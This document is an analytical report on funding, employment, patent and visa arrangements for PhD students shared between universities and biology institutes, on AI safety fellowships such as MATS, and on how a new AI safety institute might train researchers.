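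## Costs, employment and ownership when two institutions share a student

A Stanford PhD student in biology can cost more to support for a year than a postdoc at Arc, because someone has to pay the student's tuition as well as the stipend. An institute and a university that share a student have to agree on how to divide this cost, who employs the student, who owns any inventions and who arranges any visa.

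### What a student costs

The annual cost of a PhD student is the sum of the stipend, tuition and fees, health insurance, and any charge the university makes for running the programme. Stanford publishes enough figures to work out most of this cost for 2026–27.

The stipend is $58,460, according to Stanford Biosciences' *What is included in the offer of admission?*. Tuition depends on the student's progress. Stanford University's *2026-2027 Graduate and Professional Tuition Rates* lists $14,180 a quarter for a student taking eight to ten units of courses and research, and $4,254 for one who has met every requirement except the thesis. A full year of health insurance costs $8,808, according to Stanford University's *Student Health Insurance Plan 2026-2027 Final Premium Rates*. Stanford University's *2026-2027 Non-Tuition Charges & Fees* lists $281 a quarter for the campus health service and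 $95 for technology, along with some smaller charges omitted from the table below.

| Four quarters at Stanford, 2026–27 | Taking 8–10 units | Only the thesis left |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $58,460 | $58,460 |
| Tuition | $56,720 | $17,016 |
| Health insurance | $8,808 | $8,808 |
| Health service and technology fees | $1,504 | $1,504 |
| Total | $125,492 | $85,788 |

The table does not list a programme charge because neither Arc nor Stanford seems to have published one. An institute negotiating its first agreement should still ask whether the university will charge one, since the university pays for admissions and first-year teaching whether or not the student later joins a university laboratory.

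Stanford's total isn't unusual for a rich private university. Washington University in St. Louis's *2026-2027 Financial Support* lists items that add up to about $116,000 a year, with a much lower stipend than Stanford's but higher tuition. Columbia GSAS's *Fellowship Support for PhD Students in Natural Sciences Departments* gives a total of $117,533 for an international student.

Arc pays its postdocs at least $80,000. If benefits and payroll taxes add a quarter to that, which is a guess, a postdoc costs about $100,000 a year. A Stanford student would then cost about 25% more than a postdoc while taking units and about 14% less once only the thesis remained. Students are therefore probably not cheap labour for an institute that pays the full price.

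### Who pays the tuition

Many laboratories at Stanford don't pay the full tuition for their research assistants, because the university covers part of it. Stanford University's *Stanford will cover more tuition costs for research assistants* (2026) announced that the university's share would rise from 55% to 75% in 2026–27 for students hired on grants that pay the full rate for overheads. On other grants, the share stays at 40%.

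For the student in the left-hand column of the table, a 75% allowance would reduce the annual cost to about $83,000, and a 40% allowance would reduce it to about $103,000. The university's contribution can therefore determine whether a student costs more or less than a postdoc.

An institute may not get the same discount. The increase doesn't apply in Stanford's School of Medicine, which has its own budget and funding model, and several of Arc's investigators are professors there. Stanford also has less reason to subsidise a student whose professor brings the university no overhead payments. But a student who spends nearly all day in the institute's building costs the university very little, so the institute has a good argument for paying less than the published tuition.

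### Janelia's rule against outside money

Students can also bring in money by winning fellowships. In *Support for Students*, Stanford Biosciences especially encourages first- and second-year students to apply for awards such as the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship. Such a fellowship reduces the student's cost to the laboratory and looks good on a CV.

Janelia generally doesn't allow its researchers to take outside funding. HHMI takes no federal financial assistance, and Janelia's *Grants, Fellowships, and Awards* permits no exceptions for federal money. Janelia's researchers may not apply for government grants or accept fellowships from government agencies, including the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also may not take grants from companies or other nonprofits. Another institution may not list them as unpaid collaborators on its application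 for a government grant, although a Janelia laboratory head may write a letter offering to help without payment.

The policy applies to "all researchers at Janelia" and has no separate rule for graduate students, so it seems to cover them. But it makes an exception for visiting researchers affiliated with another research institution. They may have grant funding through that institution, provided they don't use it to support the work of Janelia's own researchers. The policy counts any money from a federal agency as a grant, so a Hopkins student with an NSF fellowship might hope to qualify for this exception. However, someone who lives on a Janelia stipend for almost five years isn't clearly a visitor. An applicant who already has a federal fellowship should get a written answer from Janelia before choosing a laboratory there.

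Janelia lets postdocs hold some private fellowships in name while HHMI pays. The Life Sciences Research Foundation, the Jane Coffin Childs Memorial Fund, the Helen Hay Whitney Foundation and the Damon Runyon Cancer Research Foundation all treat winners at Janelia as their fellows. The Burroughs Wellcome Fund has a five-year award that covers the end of a postdoc and the start of a faculty job. HHMI pays for the years at Janelia, and the fund starts paying when the winner becomes a professor elsewhere.

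These arrangements preserve the prestige of the award, which probably matters more to the postdoc than the money. Postdocs who are about to leave can also, with approval from Janelia's executive director, apply for a grant through their next institution, as long as the grant starts after they leave. This reduces the disadvantage of leaving Janelia without a record of winning grants, but only for people who already have a position elsewhere.

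HHMI can afford to replace the money its researchers turn down. A new institute that copied the rule would avoid the reporting and other obligations of government grants, but it would have to pay for every student and postdoc itself.

### A federal grant that names Janelia

Hopkins has a federal grant for training neuroscience students. According to NIH's *Training Program in Neuroscience* (2024), the programme's 73 training faculty come from 14 university departments, several associated institutes and Janelia. The grant was worth $418,525 in 2024 and paid for eight places in a programme of 84 students.

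This is compatible with HHMI's rule if the NIH money stays at Hopkins. NIH pays Hopkins, which can give its eight places to students who are in their first year or working in Hopkins laboratories. Janelia pays for students once they move to its campus, so no federal money has to reach HHMI. A student could even have a federally funded first year before moving to Janelia.

It is less clear how the summary's mention of Janelia fits with the ban on naming its scientists as collaborators in government grant applications. HHMI may distinguish between a research project and a list of potential student supervisors. Still, an institute that refuses government money can be part of a training programme that receives it.

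The grant came to about $52,000 a place. Hopkins's minimum stipend rose to $47,000 that July, which left little for tuition and insurance.

### Who employs the student

In a joint programme, one institution can enrol a student while another employs them. A student at Janelia remains enrolled at Hopkins but receives a stipend and health insurance from Janelia. Janelia doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it counts its students as employees.

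The difference matters most when the university's students have a union. PhD students at Johns Hopkins have one, and The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2024) reported that their contract set a minimum stipend of $47,000 from July 2024, rising to $50,000 and then $52,000 over the next two years. The overall increase was around 32% across departments.

A union contract normally binds only the employer that signed it. The Hopkins contract therefore probably covers a joint student during the year in Baltimore, when Hopkins provides the stipend, but it might not cover the same student at Janelia. The newspaper's report on the contract doesn't mention Janelia.

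In practice, Janelia has to take account of the Hopkins minimum, because students could choose to stay in Baltimore if Janelia paid noticeably less. Disputes about working hours or a supervisor's behaviour are harder to resolve than pay, because the union may have no formal procedure for complaints against the institute. The affiliation agreement should say where a student can complain and which organisation has to act.

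HHMI's investigators at universities are faculty members who become HHMI employees while continuing to work at the university. Some of the people in their laboratories also become HHMI employees, so members of the same laboratory can have different employers.

### Inventions and publication

If a student enrolled at Stanford invents a gene-editing method at Arc, both organisations could reasonably claim the invention. The student used Arc's equipment and has a supervisor who is both an Arc employee and a Stanford professor.

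American law gives an invention first to the person who made it, who has usually signed a contract to assign it to someone else. If that person has signed conflicting contracts, an institution can lose its claim. In the late 1980s, a Stanford researcher, Mark Holodniy, went to a biotechnology company called Cetus to learn a technique for copying DNA. He had agreed to assign inventions to Stanford, but then signed a form that immediately assigned them to Cetus. Stanford later patented a way of measuring HIV that came out of this work, and sued Roche, which had bought Cetus's business in the technique. Stanford lost, and in 2011 the Supreme Court confirmed that a federal research grant does not automatically make a university the owner of its researchers' inventions.

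Holodniy was at Cetus for only a few months. A PhD student may spend five years at an institute and sign forms for two organisations at the start, probably without a lawyer. An affiliation agreement can prevent the conflict by stating who owns what and which organisation files and licenses the patents. A single licensor matters because co-owners of an American patent can each license it without the other's permission unless they have agreed otherwise.

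HHMI's policy for inventions made in its laboratories at universities, *Intellectual Property Protection and Licensing at Host Institutions*, explicitly excludes Janelia. This makes sense because HHMI owns the Janelia campus and employs its scientists, so there is usually no host university to bargain with. A Hopkins student is an exception. Janelia and Hopkins presumably have terms for this, but they don't seem to have published them.

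Arc Institute appears to handle at least some patents itself rather than leaving them all to its partner universities. When it had nearly 200 people, it advertised for a patent agent to prepare applications with its inventors and report to a head of intellectual property and licensing. It is unclear how Arc divides ownership or income with the universities when the inventor is a student.

Patenting can also delay publication. In many countries, an inventor who publishes before filing loses the right to a patent, while the United States allows a year to file after publication. An institute may therefore want to read a paper before the student submits it, and hold it back while a patent agent writes the application. A few weeks' delay does little harm to a five-year project, but the student could lose credit if a competitor publishes first during a longer one. An open-ended right to delay could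 stop the student from graduating, because the thesis defence includes a public seminar.

The supervisor may be in a difficult position here, since they are responsible for the student's progress but work for the institute that wants the patent. A sensible agreement would give the institute a short, fixed period to file for the patent and no right to block a thesis after that. It would also let the student appeal to someone at the university who has no stake in the invention.

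### Student visas

Hopkins sponsors the visas of international students at Janelia. This is an advantage of a joint programme, because a small institute doesn't need its own government authorisation to enrol foreign students.

The institute must still make sure that a student can legally work there. Most international PhD students have F-1 status, which allows employment on campus. An outside laboratory can count as on campus if it is "educationally affiliated" with the university. The regulation, quoted in Oklahoma State University's *OSU On-Campus Employment at an Educationally Affiliated Off-Site Location*, requires a connection with the university's established curriculum or with contractually funded research projects at postgraduate level. Oklahoma State also asks the student for a copy of the affiliation agreement, so an informal understanding between two professors would not be enough.

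Stony Brook University's *On-Campus Employment at an Off-Site Location* limits such employment to 20 hours a week while classes are in session. Research for a student's own thesis presumably counts as study rather than employment, but a student who also has paid duties at the institute should check with the university before starting them.

Students on F-1 visas can also work for an outside organisation through curricular practical training, in which the work forms part of the degree. In August 2026, the government limited this to training required of every student in a programme, which would have excluded optional placements. A federal judge suspended the restriction on 17 November while the case continues, according to *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jackson Lewis. An institute that takes only a few of a university's students would be safer relying on a formal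 affiliation.

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published a rule that would have limited many students and exchange visitors to stays of four years unless they got an extension, and restricted some joint-degree programmes. A biology PhD usually takes longer than four years, so almost every international student on one would have needed an extension to finish. A federal judge struck the rule down on 16 November, before it took effect (*Federal Court Vacates Rule That Would Have Ended “Duration of Status”*, The National Law Review, 2026). Students can still stay for as long as their programme lasts, although the law firm Jackson Lewis expects the government to appeal.

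### Visas for postdocs

An institute that hires a foreign postdoc on its own has to sponsor the visa, because universities don't sponsor visas for these hires. Its options include the J-1 exchange visa, if it is an approved sponsor, and the H-1B, a temporary work visa for specialised jobs.

Most companies must enter a lottery for a limited number of new H-1B visas each year, but many research institutes are exempt. According to Shusterman's *H-1B Modernization Rule*, an immigration law firm's guide, a nonprofit research organisation now qualifies for the exemption if research is a "fundamental activity". Under the old rule, research had to be its main activity or mission. The new test took effect on 17 January 2025 and should help organisations that combine research with a lot of teaching or policy work.

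A nonprofit can also qualify for exemption from the H-1B visa cap through a university. According to Duane Morris' *Navigating H1B Cap* (2025), another law firm's guide, the nonprofit needs an active working relationship with the university in research or education, and one of its fundamental activities must contribute directly to the university's work. An affiliation agreement that brings in PhD students could therefore make it easier to hire foreign postdocs too.

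Institutes were exempt from the lottery but still subject to a new fee. On 19 September 2025, President Trump announced a $100,000 payment for new H-1B petitions. A month later, the government clarified that it applied only to people outside the United States, according to AIP's *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics. An institute could still hire, without paying the fee, a foreign student who had just finished a PhD at an American university. But bringing in a postdoc from Germany on an H-1B would have cost it more than a year's pay at Arc's minimum salary. Only 85 petitioners had paid the fee by February 2026, according to FBT Gibbons' *Federal Court Strikes Down $100,000 H-1B Fee*.

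Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. A judge in Washington, DC, upheld it in December 2025, but a judge in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. Trump extended the fee in September 2026 for another year. On 30 September, a judge in California also blocked it because the agencies had not followed the required procedure for making rules. The government appealed on 9 October (Financial Express, *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection*, 2026).

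For now, employers don't have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee. *Good News as US Begins Visa Approval After Court Issues Order* (Ibemere, 2026) reported that the government had started approving petitions without the fee, though some were taking longer than they should. *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the government says it intends to collect the fee if the courts lift their orders. Institutes that hire from abroad should therefore be cautious about treating the fee as gone.

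The government has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265 that would apply only to employers subject to the annual limit. If it comes into force, the exemption will become much more valuable, because exempt research institutes will avoid this fee as well as the lottery.

### When the university admits fewer students

An institute can be left without students if its partner stops admitting them, even if it can fund them, has agreed on patents and handles the paperwork well. Admissions to the Hopkins neuroscience programme have fallen sharply, as part of a wider pattern.

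| University | Planned or actual cut |
|---|---|
| Harvard | 75% in the sciences for two years, later reduced to 50%; 60% in the arts and humanities |
| Pennsylvania | 33% in one admissions cycle |
| Chicago | 30% fewer enrolled PhD students by 2030–31 |
| Brown | About 20% below its targets |

Most of these figures come from Yale Alumni Magazine's *Graduate School will limit enrollment*, which attributes the cuts to higher taxes on endowment income, less research funding and uncertainty about future federal grants. Brown's provost told the faculty that costs would rise by 7.3% if the university kept admitting doctoral students at its recent rate, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown to reduce PhD admissions by 20% this application cycle* (2025).

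Harvard scaled back its planned cut to PhD admissions in the sciences within about a month. Times Higher Education's *Harvard’s slashing of PhD numbers is long overdue* (2026) attributes the smaller cut to faculty pressure and the return of much of the research funding that the government had cancelled. IBTimes UK reported that the original plan would have reduced one biology department's intake from 12 students to three. An institute that depended on that department would have had very little time to find students elsewhere.

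Many biology programmes seem to be shrinking their PhD classes. *Nature* surveyed about 80 programmes, and 40 of the 45 that replied had reduced their classes or planned to, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *PhD programs shrink amid federal spending cuts*. Programmes that had made cuts may have been more likely to reply, but even if none of the others made any, those 40 are about half of all the programmes surveyed.

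Neuroscience programmes were more evenly divided, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience Ph.D. programs adjust admissions in response to U.S. funding uncertainty*. The heads of nine programmes expected to admit roughly their usual number of students, while the heads of eight expected to admit fewer. UC Berkeley, one of Arc's partners, planned to cut its class by 20%.

In an AIP survey of American physics and astronomy departments, 55% of those with PhD programmes made fewer offers to international students for autumn 2026 than the year before. About as many departments increased their offers to American students as reduced them. Total international enrolment at American colleges fell by 2.7% in 2025–26, and early figures showed a further drop of 9% in autumn 2026 at the institutions surveyed, according to Higher Ed Dive's *DHS’ 4-year cap on student visa stays struck down by federal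 judge*.

The University of Arizona's *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent* (2026) reported that the university's doctoral admissions grew and its international admissions fell by only 1%, compared with an average fall of 17% at similar public universities. An institute choosing a partner university could reasonably give stable admissions as much weight as reputation.

A small institute is especially exposed to these cuts. An institute that attracts one in ten of a programme's 20 new students each year gets two. If the programme halves its intake, the institute can expect one a year, and in some years it will get none.

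An institute with enough money could offer to pay for extra student places, since universities are cutting places mainly to save money. At Stanford's 2026–27 prices, five years would cost at most about $630,000 per student, because the annual rate falls once a student has only the thesis left. Arc's $3.79 million for "University Fellowships" at Stanford would pay for about 30 years of student support at the higher rate.

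The main problem with this plan is that the institute could pay for a student's first year and the student could then choose a university laboratory, while the university might worry about having to support a student it hadn't budgeted for. The two institutions could agree that the institute will pay for a fixed number of places each year, whichever laboratories the students choose. This would cost the institute more for each student who joins it, but give the university a good reason to keep its programme open.

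## How AI safety researchers are trained now

Short research fellowships that don't lead to a degree seem to be the default way into AI safety research, according to Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviews about three years of writing on hiring in the field. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish such a fellowship in 2026. Other researchers do a PhD in a university group that works on safety, and some do both.

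MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is one of the best-known fellowships and publishes more about its results than most. The nonprofit runs its programme in Berkeley, California, and in London. It has no formal connection with UC Berkeley, and its fellows don't become students there.

### Getting into MATS

MATS accepts applications from anyone aged 18 or over, with or without experience in AI safety, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Applicants first choose one or more broad areas, such as empirical research, theory or policy. Those who advance apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer.

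MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Fellows know whom they will work with before they arrive, which makes the process closer to the European custom, or to HHMI's original plan for Janelia, than to an American biology PhD.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of application data, gives the numbers for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
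|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model screened the applications, then scored the remaining ones against written criteria. In the empirical track, research skills made up half the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. These two steps removed 1,399 people before they could apply to a mentor. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS forbids applicants from using language models to write their applications unless a particular test or form allows it.

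Applying takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on one MATS application, including 13 on the parts for specific streams. The application led to a work test but no offer. In summer 2026, 393 people reached a work test or interview but did not receive an offer.

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, and the rate later fell to 4.3%, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

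MATS accepts a small share of its applicants, but their applications only partly predict which fellows will do well. A companion analysis, MATS (2026), compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. Information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to the ratings.

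The analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. This is probably right for choosing among strong applicants, but most of those with the worst scores never became fellows, so nobody knows how they would have done. The mentors' ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors' scores for different qualities tended to rise and fall together, so the scores may reflect one general impression of the fellow.

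### A few months with a mentor, then perhaps a year

MATS's main programme is full time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. That year's summer cohort was its largest to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

Fellows can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, so someone on a ten-week programme might get only about ten hours of meetings. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors weekly, track progress and help when a project gets stuck. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. They have no thesis committee, so the mentor's opinion matters a lot for what they do next.

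How fellows get a project depends on the stream, as the descriptions in MATS's *Autumn 2026* show. Mentors from the AI company Anthropic pitch projects at the start, and fellows try some for about a week before stating their preferences. The trial week is a bit like a PhD rotation, but much shorter. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that does mathematical work on neural networks, the fellow and mentor choose the project together, and two or three hours of meetings a week are not uncommon. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and fellows work out how to pursue it.

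A fellow who joins a well-defined project can produce results in ten weeks but gets little practice in choosing a question or abandoning a bad one, while a PhD student has years to do both.

For winter 2027, MATS pays $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for 12 weeks, and also covers housing, travel and most weekday meals. The same rate would come to $83,200 over a full year, slightly more than Arc's minimum salary for a postdoc and far more than a Stanford biology student's stipend. MATS also offers fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing, two and a half times the stipend, so an institute that copied the programme would need to budget for computing too.

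Fellows can then apply to continue for another six to 12 months, again with funding. They need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and about 80% of those who apply get in. MATS said when advertising the summer 2026 programme that about 75% of all fellows continue. The extension after the autumn 2026 programme pays $7,680 a month.

For most fellows, MATS lasts about 8 to 15 months. That is long enough to finish a paper and perhaps start a second project, but much shorter than a PhD.

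Roughly half of MATS fellows are international. MATS provides J-1 visas for its American programme without a university's help, but it doesn't offer visa support for London.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program and ERA

Anthropic runs its own fellowship in addition to mentoring at MATS. The next cohort should start in January 2027 and last four months, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Applicants need to be good at programming in Python but don't need a PhD, publications or experience in machine learning. Some tracks cover AI safety and security, but others cover reinforcement learning, the performance of machine-learning systems, and economics and policy, so not every fellow trains as a safety researcher.

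The biggest difference from MATS is that the organisation training the fellows might also hire them. Anthropic looks for people who would be interested in a full-time job there, though it doesn't guarantee any offers. Both sides should learn far more from four months of working together than from an interview. Mentors also have a stronger reason to spend time on a beginner who might become a colleague.

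ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge, England, has supported more than 200 people, according to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*. It gives fellows considerable freedom to take charge of a specific research problem. Its fellows seem more likely than MATS fellows to go on to another fellowship. In Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis of 647 alumni profiles from nine programmes, 20% of ERA's fellows did so, compared with 7% of MATS's.

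Across the nine programmes, 11% of fellows went on to another programme. Clay considered this inefficient, while a reader compared it to undergraduates doing several internships. The comparison is fair if each fellowship teaches something new. A second short project with a different mentor could be good training, but if a fellow takes it only because no job is available, the problem is the lack of jobs.

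### PhDs in safety groups

Students can also train in AI safety through a university PhD. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, for instance, doesn't award degrees, so a student applies to a Berkeley department, usually computer science, and then works with a professor connected to the centre. The number of places therefore depends on the department's admissions and on how many professors want to supervise safety research.

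Philanthropic fellowships can fund some of these students. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, has offered the Vitalik Buterin fellowships for PhD students who work on catastrophic risks from AI. A student with a fellowship costs the supervisor less and may have more freedom to choose a topic. But the student still needs admission to a university and a professor willing to supervise them, so the money helps most when a suitable supervisor has no funding.

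Some people do a fellowship first and a PhD afterwards. In December 2024, MATS found that 22% of the fellows from its spring 2024 extension were pursuing a PhD. This order makes sense for someone who isn't sure about research, since a fellowship lets them try it for a few months before committing to a PhD. They can also then apply to universities with a paper and a reference from a safety researcher.

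A few months with the right mentor may impress a safety organisation more than a PhD alone. Employers interviewed by MATS in late 2025 trusted assessments from safety researchers they knew, but put little weight on general academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A PhD student in an established safety group can get a trusted reference there, while a student elsewhere may need to find a mentor outside the university.

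### Mila and LawZero in Montreal

Mila, a nonprofit AI institute in Montreal, has closer university ties than most independent AI organisations. Its core professors hold posts at Quebec universities, including Université de Montréal and McGill. Prospective students ask Mila for a supervisor and apply separately to the university, which admits them and awards their degrees.

Mila combines two arrangements used by biology institutes. Its professors can supervise students because they belong to a university, as at Arc, but students also approach the institute directly, as at the Crick. Professors can therefore consider candidates for their own groups before they arrive, and the university still decides whom to admit.

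Mila works on AI in general. In 2025 its founder, Yoshua Bengio, a professor at Université de Montréal, launched a separate nonprofit called LawZero to develop safer AI systems. The MATS fellowship listed LawZero among the groups that its summer 2026 fellows could work with, so people can work with LawZero without enrolling in a PhD. A new institute could likewise find its first trainees through an existing fellowship while it negotiates with a university.

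### What happens to the fellows

About 80% of people who took part in MATS before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organisations in the field, according to MATS figures that Żurek cites. Clay also estimated about 80% for the nine fellowships together, but called this only a rough indication. The estimate relied partly on AI tools and on quick judgements about what counted as safety work.

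Clay's figure is probably too high because it covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to do so, although a few senior researchers may also leave it out. An estimated third to a half of all alumni mention their fellowship there. Clay found 218 profiles for MATS, which claimed 446 alumni. Żurek doubts that the true share across all such fellowships is much above 80%, and suspects that short or remote programmes do worse.

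A single figure for how many trainees go on to work in AI safety can also combine very different kinds of work. In December 2024, within five months of finishing at MATS, 61% of the fellows from the spring 2024 extension were working full time on AI safety. Only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research and 17% had not found a job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Later fellows may have done better.

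It is also hard to separate safety research from ordinary AI development. In an earlier study of its alumni, MATS found three who said they worked on AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful. Two of them were helping to train Anthropic's models, and one of those two described the job as both alignment and training. People could reasonably disagree about whether to count that fellow as a success.

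### Would they have got there anyway?

Nobody has good evidence on how much fellowships change people's careers. Laura Thomas-Walters checked 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. MATS, one of the more open programmes, had a response rate of 46%, and the 54% who didn't respond may well have done worse than those who did.

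Thomas-Walters also notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might have entered AI safety on their own. In the same discussion, Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, cited an earlier survey in which 78% of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is some evidence of an effect, but the 78% includes people who answered only "possibly", and the respondents had reason to think well of the programme.

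Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed. The programmes already have the application scores, and public records would show who had a safety job 18 months later. MATS could start with the 63 people it put on a waiting list in summer 2026, all of whom had been ranked by at least one stream. Those who never got a place would resemble the fellows much more closely than the other rejected applicants do. The numbers are small, so several programmes would probably need to pool their data.

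Another reader proposed choosing some fellows by lottery. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the strongest candidates, and that a programme short of time shouldn't pick weaker ones. This is a reasonable objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to a study of past applicants.

Kidd also argued that MATS aims to get people into safety work sooner, even if many would have got there eventually. A comparison could also test this by measuring how long each person took to find a first job. It would be less informative about the very best fellows, who were never close to being rejected. An organiser from another programme, ML4Good, thought the top three participants in a group of 15 often matter more than the other 12 combined.

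Even a perfect study of fellows' jobs wouldn't show whether they become able to lead research, because someone can be very useful on a team for years without setting its direction. The share of alumni who found organisations is perhaps the closest measure available, but starting an organisation also takes money, contacts and administrative skill.

Alumni credit fellowships with much more than research training. In a voluntary MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The last three benefits help people get jobs but don't necessarily make them better researchers.

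Future leaders are also difficult to spot early. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers early on and later revised the ratings with hindsight. The average rating hardly moved, but many individual ratings changed by a point or more on a ten-point scale. The researcher had initially rated the two who turned out strongest as "somewhat above average" and "below average". These are one person's opinions, but they are a good reason to keep giving people chances after an unremarkable first project.

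### What limits the supply of researchers

Three groups have recently asked safety organisations what kind of people they need. MATS interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, surveyed leaders across the field for *Survey results* (2025). BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, published its interviews in *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*.

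| Source | Who answered | When | What they found hard to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Senior researchers who can supervise others; research judgement |
| 80,000 Hours | 38 leaders of safety organisations | 2025 | Chiefs of staff, policy experience, Mandarin speakers, European citizens who know about AI |
| BlueDot Impact | More than ten hiring managers | Undated | People who can own and lead work independently |

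None of these samples is representative, and MATS and BlueDot both run training programmes whose case for funding depends on a shortage of suitable people. Still, an organisation that trains beginners has little obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage of senior staff.

MATS's interviews describe a self-reinforcing problem. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people properly, so organisations prefer to hire those who need little supervision. Junior researchers then have fewer places to gain the experience they need to become senior. More fellowships make this worse unless some fellows eventually become supervisors.

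MATS has also been short of mentors. For winter 2024–25, it took on fewer new mentors than it had hoped and accepted only 77 fellows. Kidd said in 2026 that strong mentors seemed much rarer than strong fellows. MATS found 100 mentors for its summer 2026 programme, but it asks them for as little as an hour a week for a few months. Taking on a PhD student or a new employee is a much bigger commitment, so fewer people could supervise someone for years than can mentor for MATS.

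Employers in the MATS interviews found research judgement, often called "research taste", the hardest skill to teach. It includes choosing a promising question, keeping a project to a sensible size and deciding what to do next without constant guidance. Some employers said that three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow had this judgement or just worked well under close supervision.

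Employers still mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda. But most of the technical organisations expected people who could invent new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine work. This forecast comes from employers who are hiring, and MATS has not checked how accurate the forecasts in its 2024 study were. If the new forecast is right, a fellowship that mainly teaches people to carry out someone else's project will become less useful.

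Good managers could relieve some of the pressure on senior researchers by noticing when projects stall, arranging help and keeping people to a timetable. Senior researchers would then have more time for scientific questions. Żurek reports that research managers are particularly hard to find, even though they don't have to be outstanding researchers themselves. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey also struggled to find people who could build and run an organisation.

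Several respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey were more encouraging about newcomers. They thought a course or fellowship could teach talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI to get hired. But they excluded technical research jobs, so this doesn't really contradict MATS's finding.

A shortage of paid jobs may matter as much as a shortage of mentors. 80,000 Hours listed more than 300 AI safety vacancies in September 2025, while Żurek expects at least 2,000 people to finish fellowships in 2026. The comparison is rough, because vacancies change during the year, some fellows do more than one programme and others return to a degree or an existing job. But many vacancies are for managers, policy staff or experienced engineers, so many new researchers must be competing for a few junior research posts.

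In its interviews, MATS also found some larger organisations that could have supervised more people but had no permission to hire them. Thomas-Walters found no public study of whether the field mainly lacks people or positions for them. Employers could help settle the question by publishing how long vacancies stay open, how many people apply and why searches fail.

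## How a standalone AI safety institute could train researchers

AI safety has many more beginners than people who can supervise them, so a new institute would have to use its senior researchers' time carefully. For the same amount of that time, the five routes would train very different numbers of people, with different abilities.

### An institute with 20 groups

Suppose a standalone AI safety institute has 20 research groups, each led by one PI. If it takes people in at a steady rate and nobody drops out, then:

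people finishing a year = people in training ÷ years each stays

At Janelia's 2019 ratios, an institute with 20 research groups would have about nine PhD students and 46 postdocs. If students spend 4.5 years at the institute after a first year at the university, about two would finish a PhD each year. If postdocs stay for four years, about 12 would leave each year.

Joint appointments could bring in more students, but Arc has not published how many it gains this way. Four students per group is an assumption, though a laboratory of Arc's size could easily hold that many. With four per group, the institute would have 80 students and produce about 18 PhDs a year.

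A six-month fellowship with 40 places, run twice a year, would produce 80 alumni annually. Six months is longer than the main MATS programme but close to the length of OpenAI's new safety fellowship, which was scheduled to run from mid-September to early February (OpenAI, 2026).

The table also assumes a PI spends one hour a week with each trainee, 46 weeks a year. MATS fellows can expect at least that much from a mentor, and *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* warns that a PhD student may get only one meeting a week.

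| | In training | Years each stays | Finish each year | PI hours per person who finishes | Hours a week for each PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students at Janelia's ratio | 9 | 4.5 | 2 | 207 | About 0.5 |
| Postdocs at Janelia's ratio | 46 | 4 | About 12 | 184 | 2.3 |
| PhD students, four a group | 80 | 4.5 | About 18 | 207 | 4 |
| Fellows | 40 | 0.5 | 80 | 23 | 2 |

An in-house graduate school could have either number of PhD students, but its PIs would also have to teach courses. Independent fellows would add very few people. If fellows led four of the 20 groups on Arc's five-year terms, fewer than one would finish each year on average.

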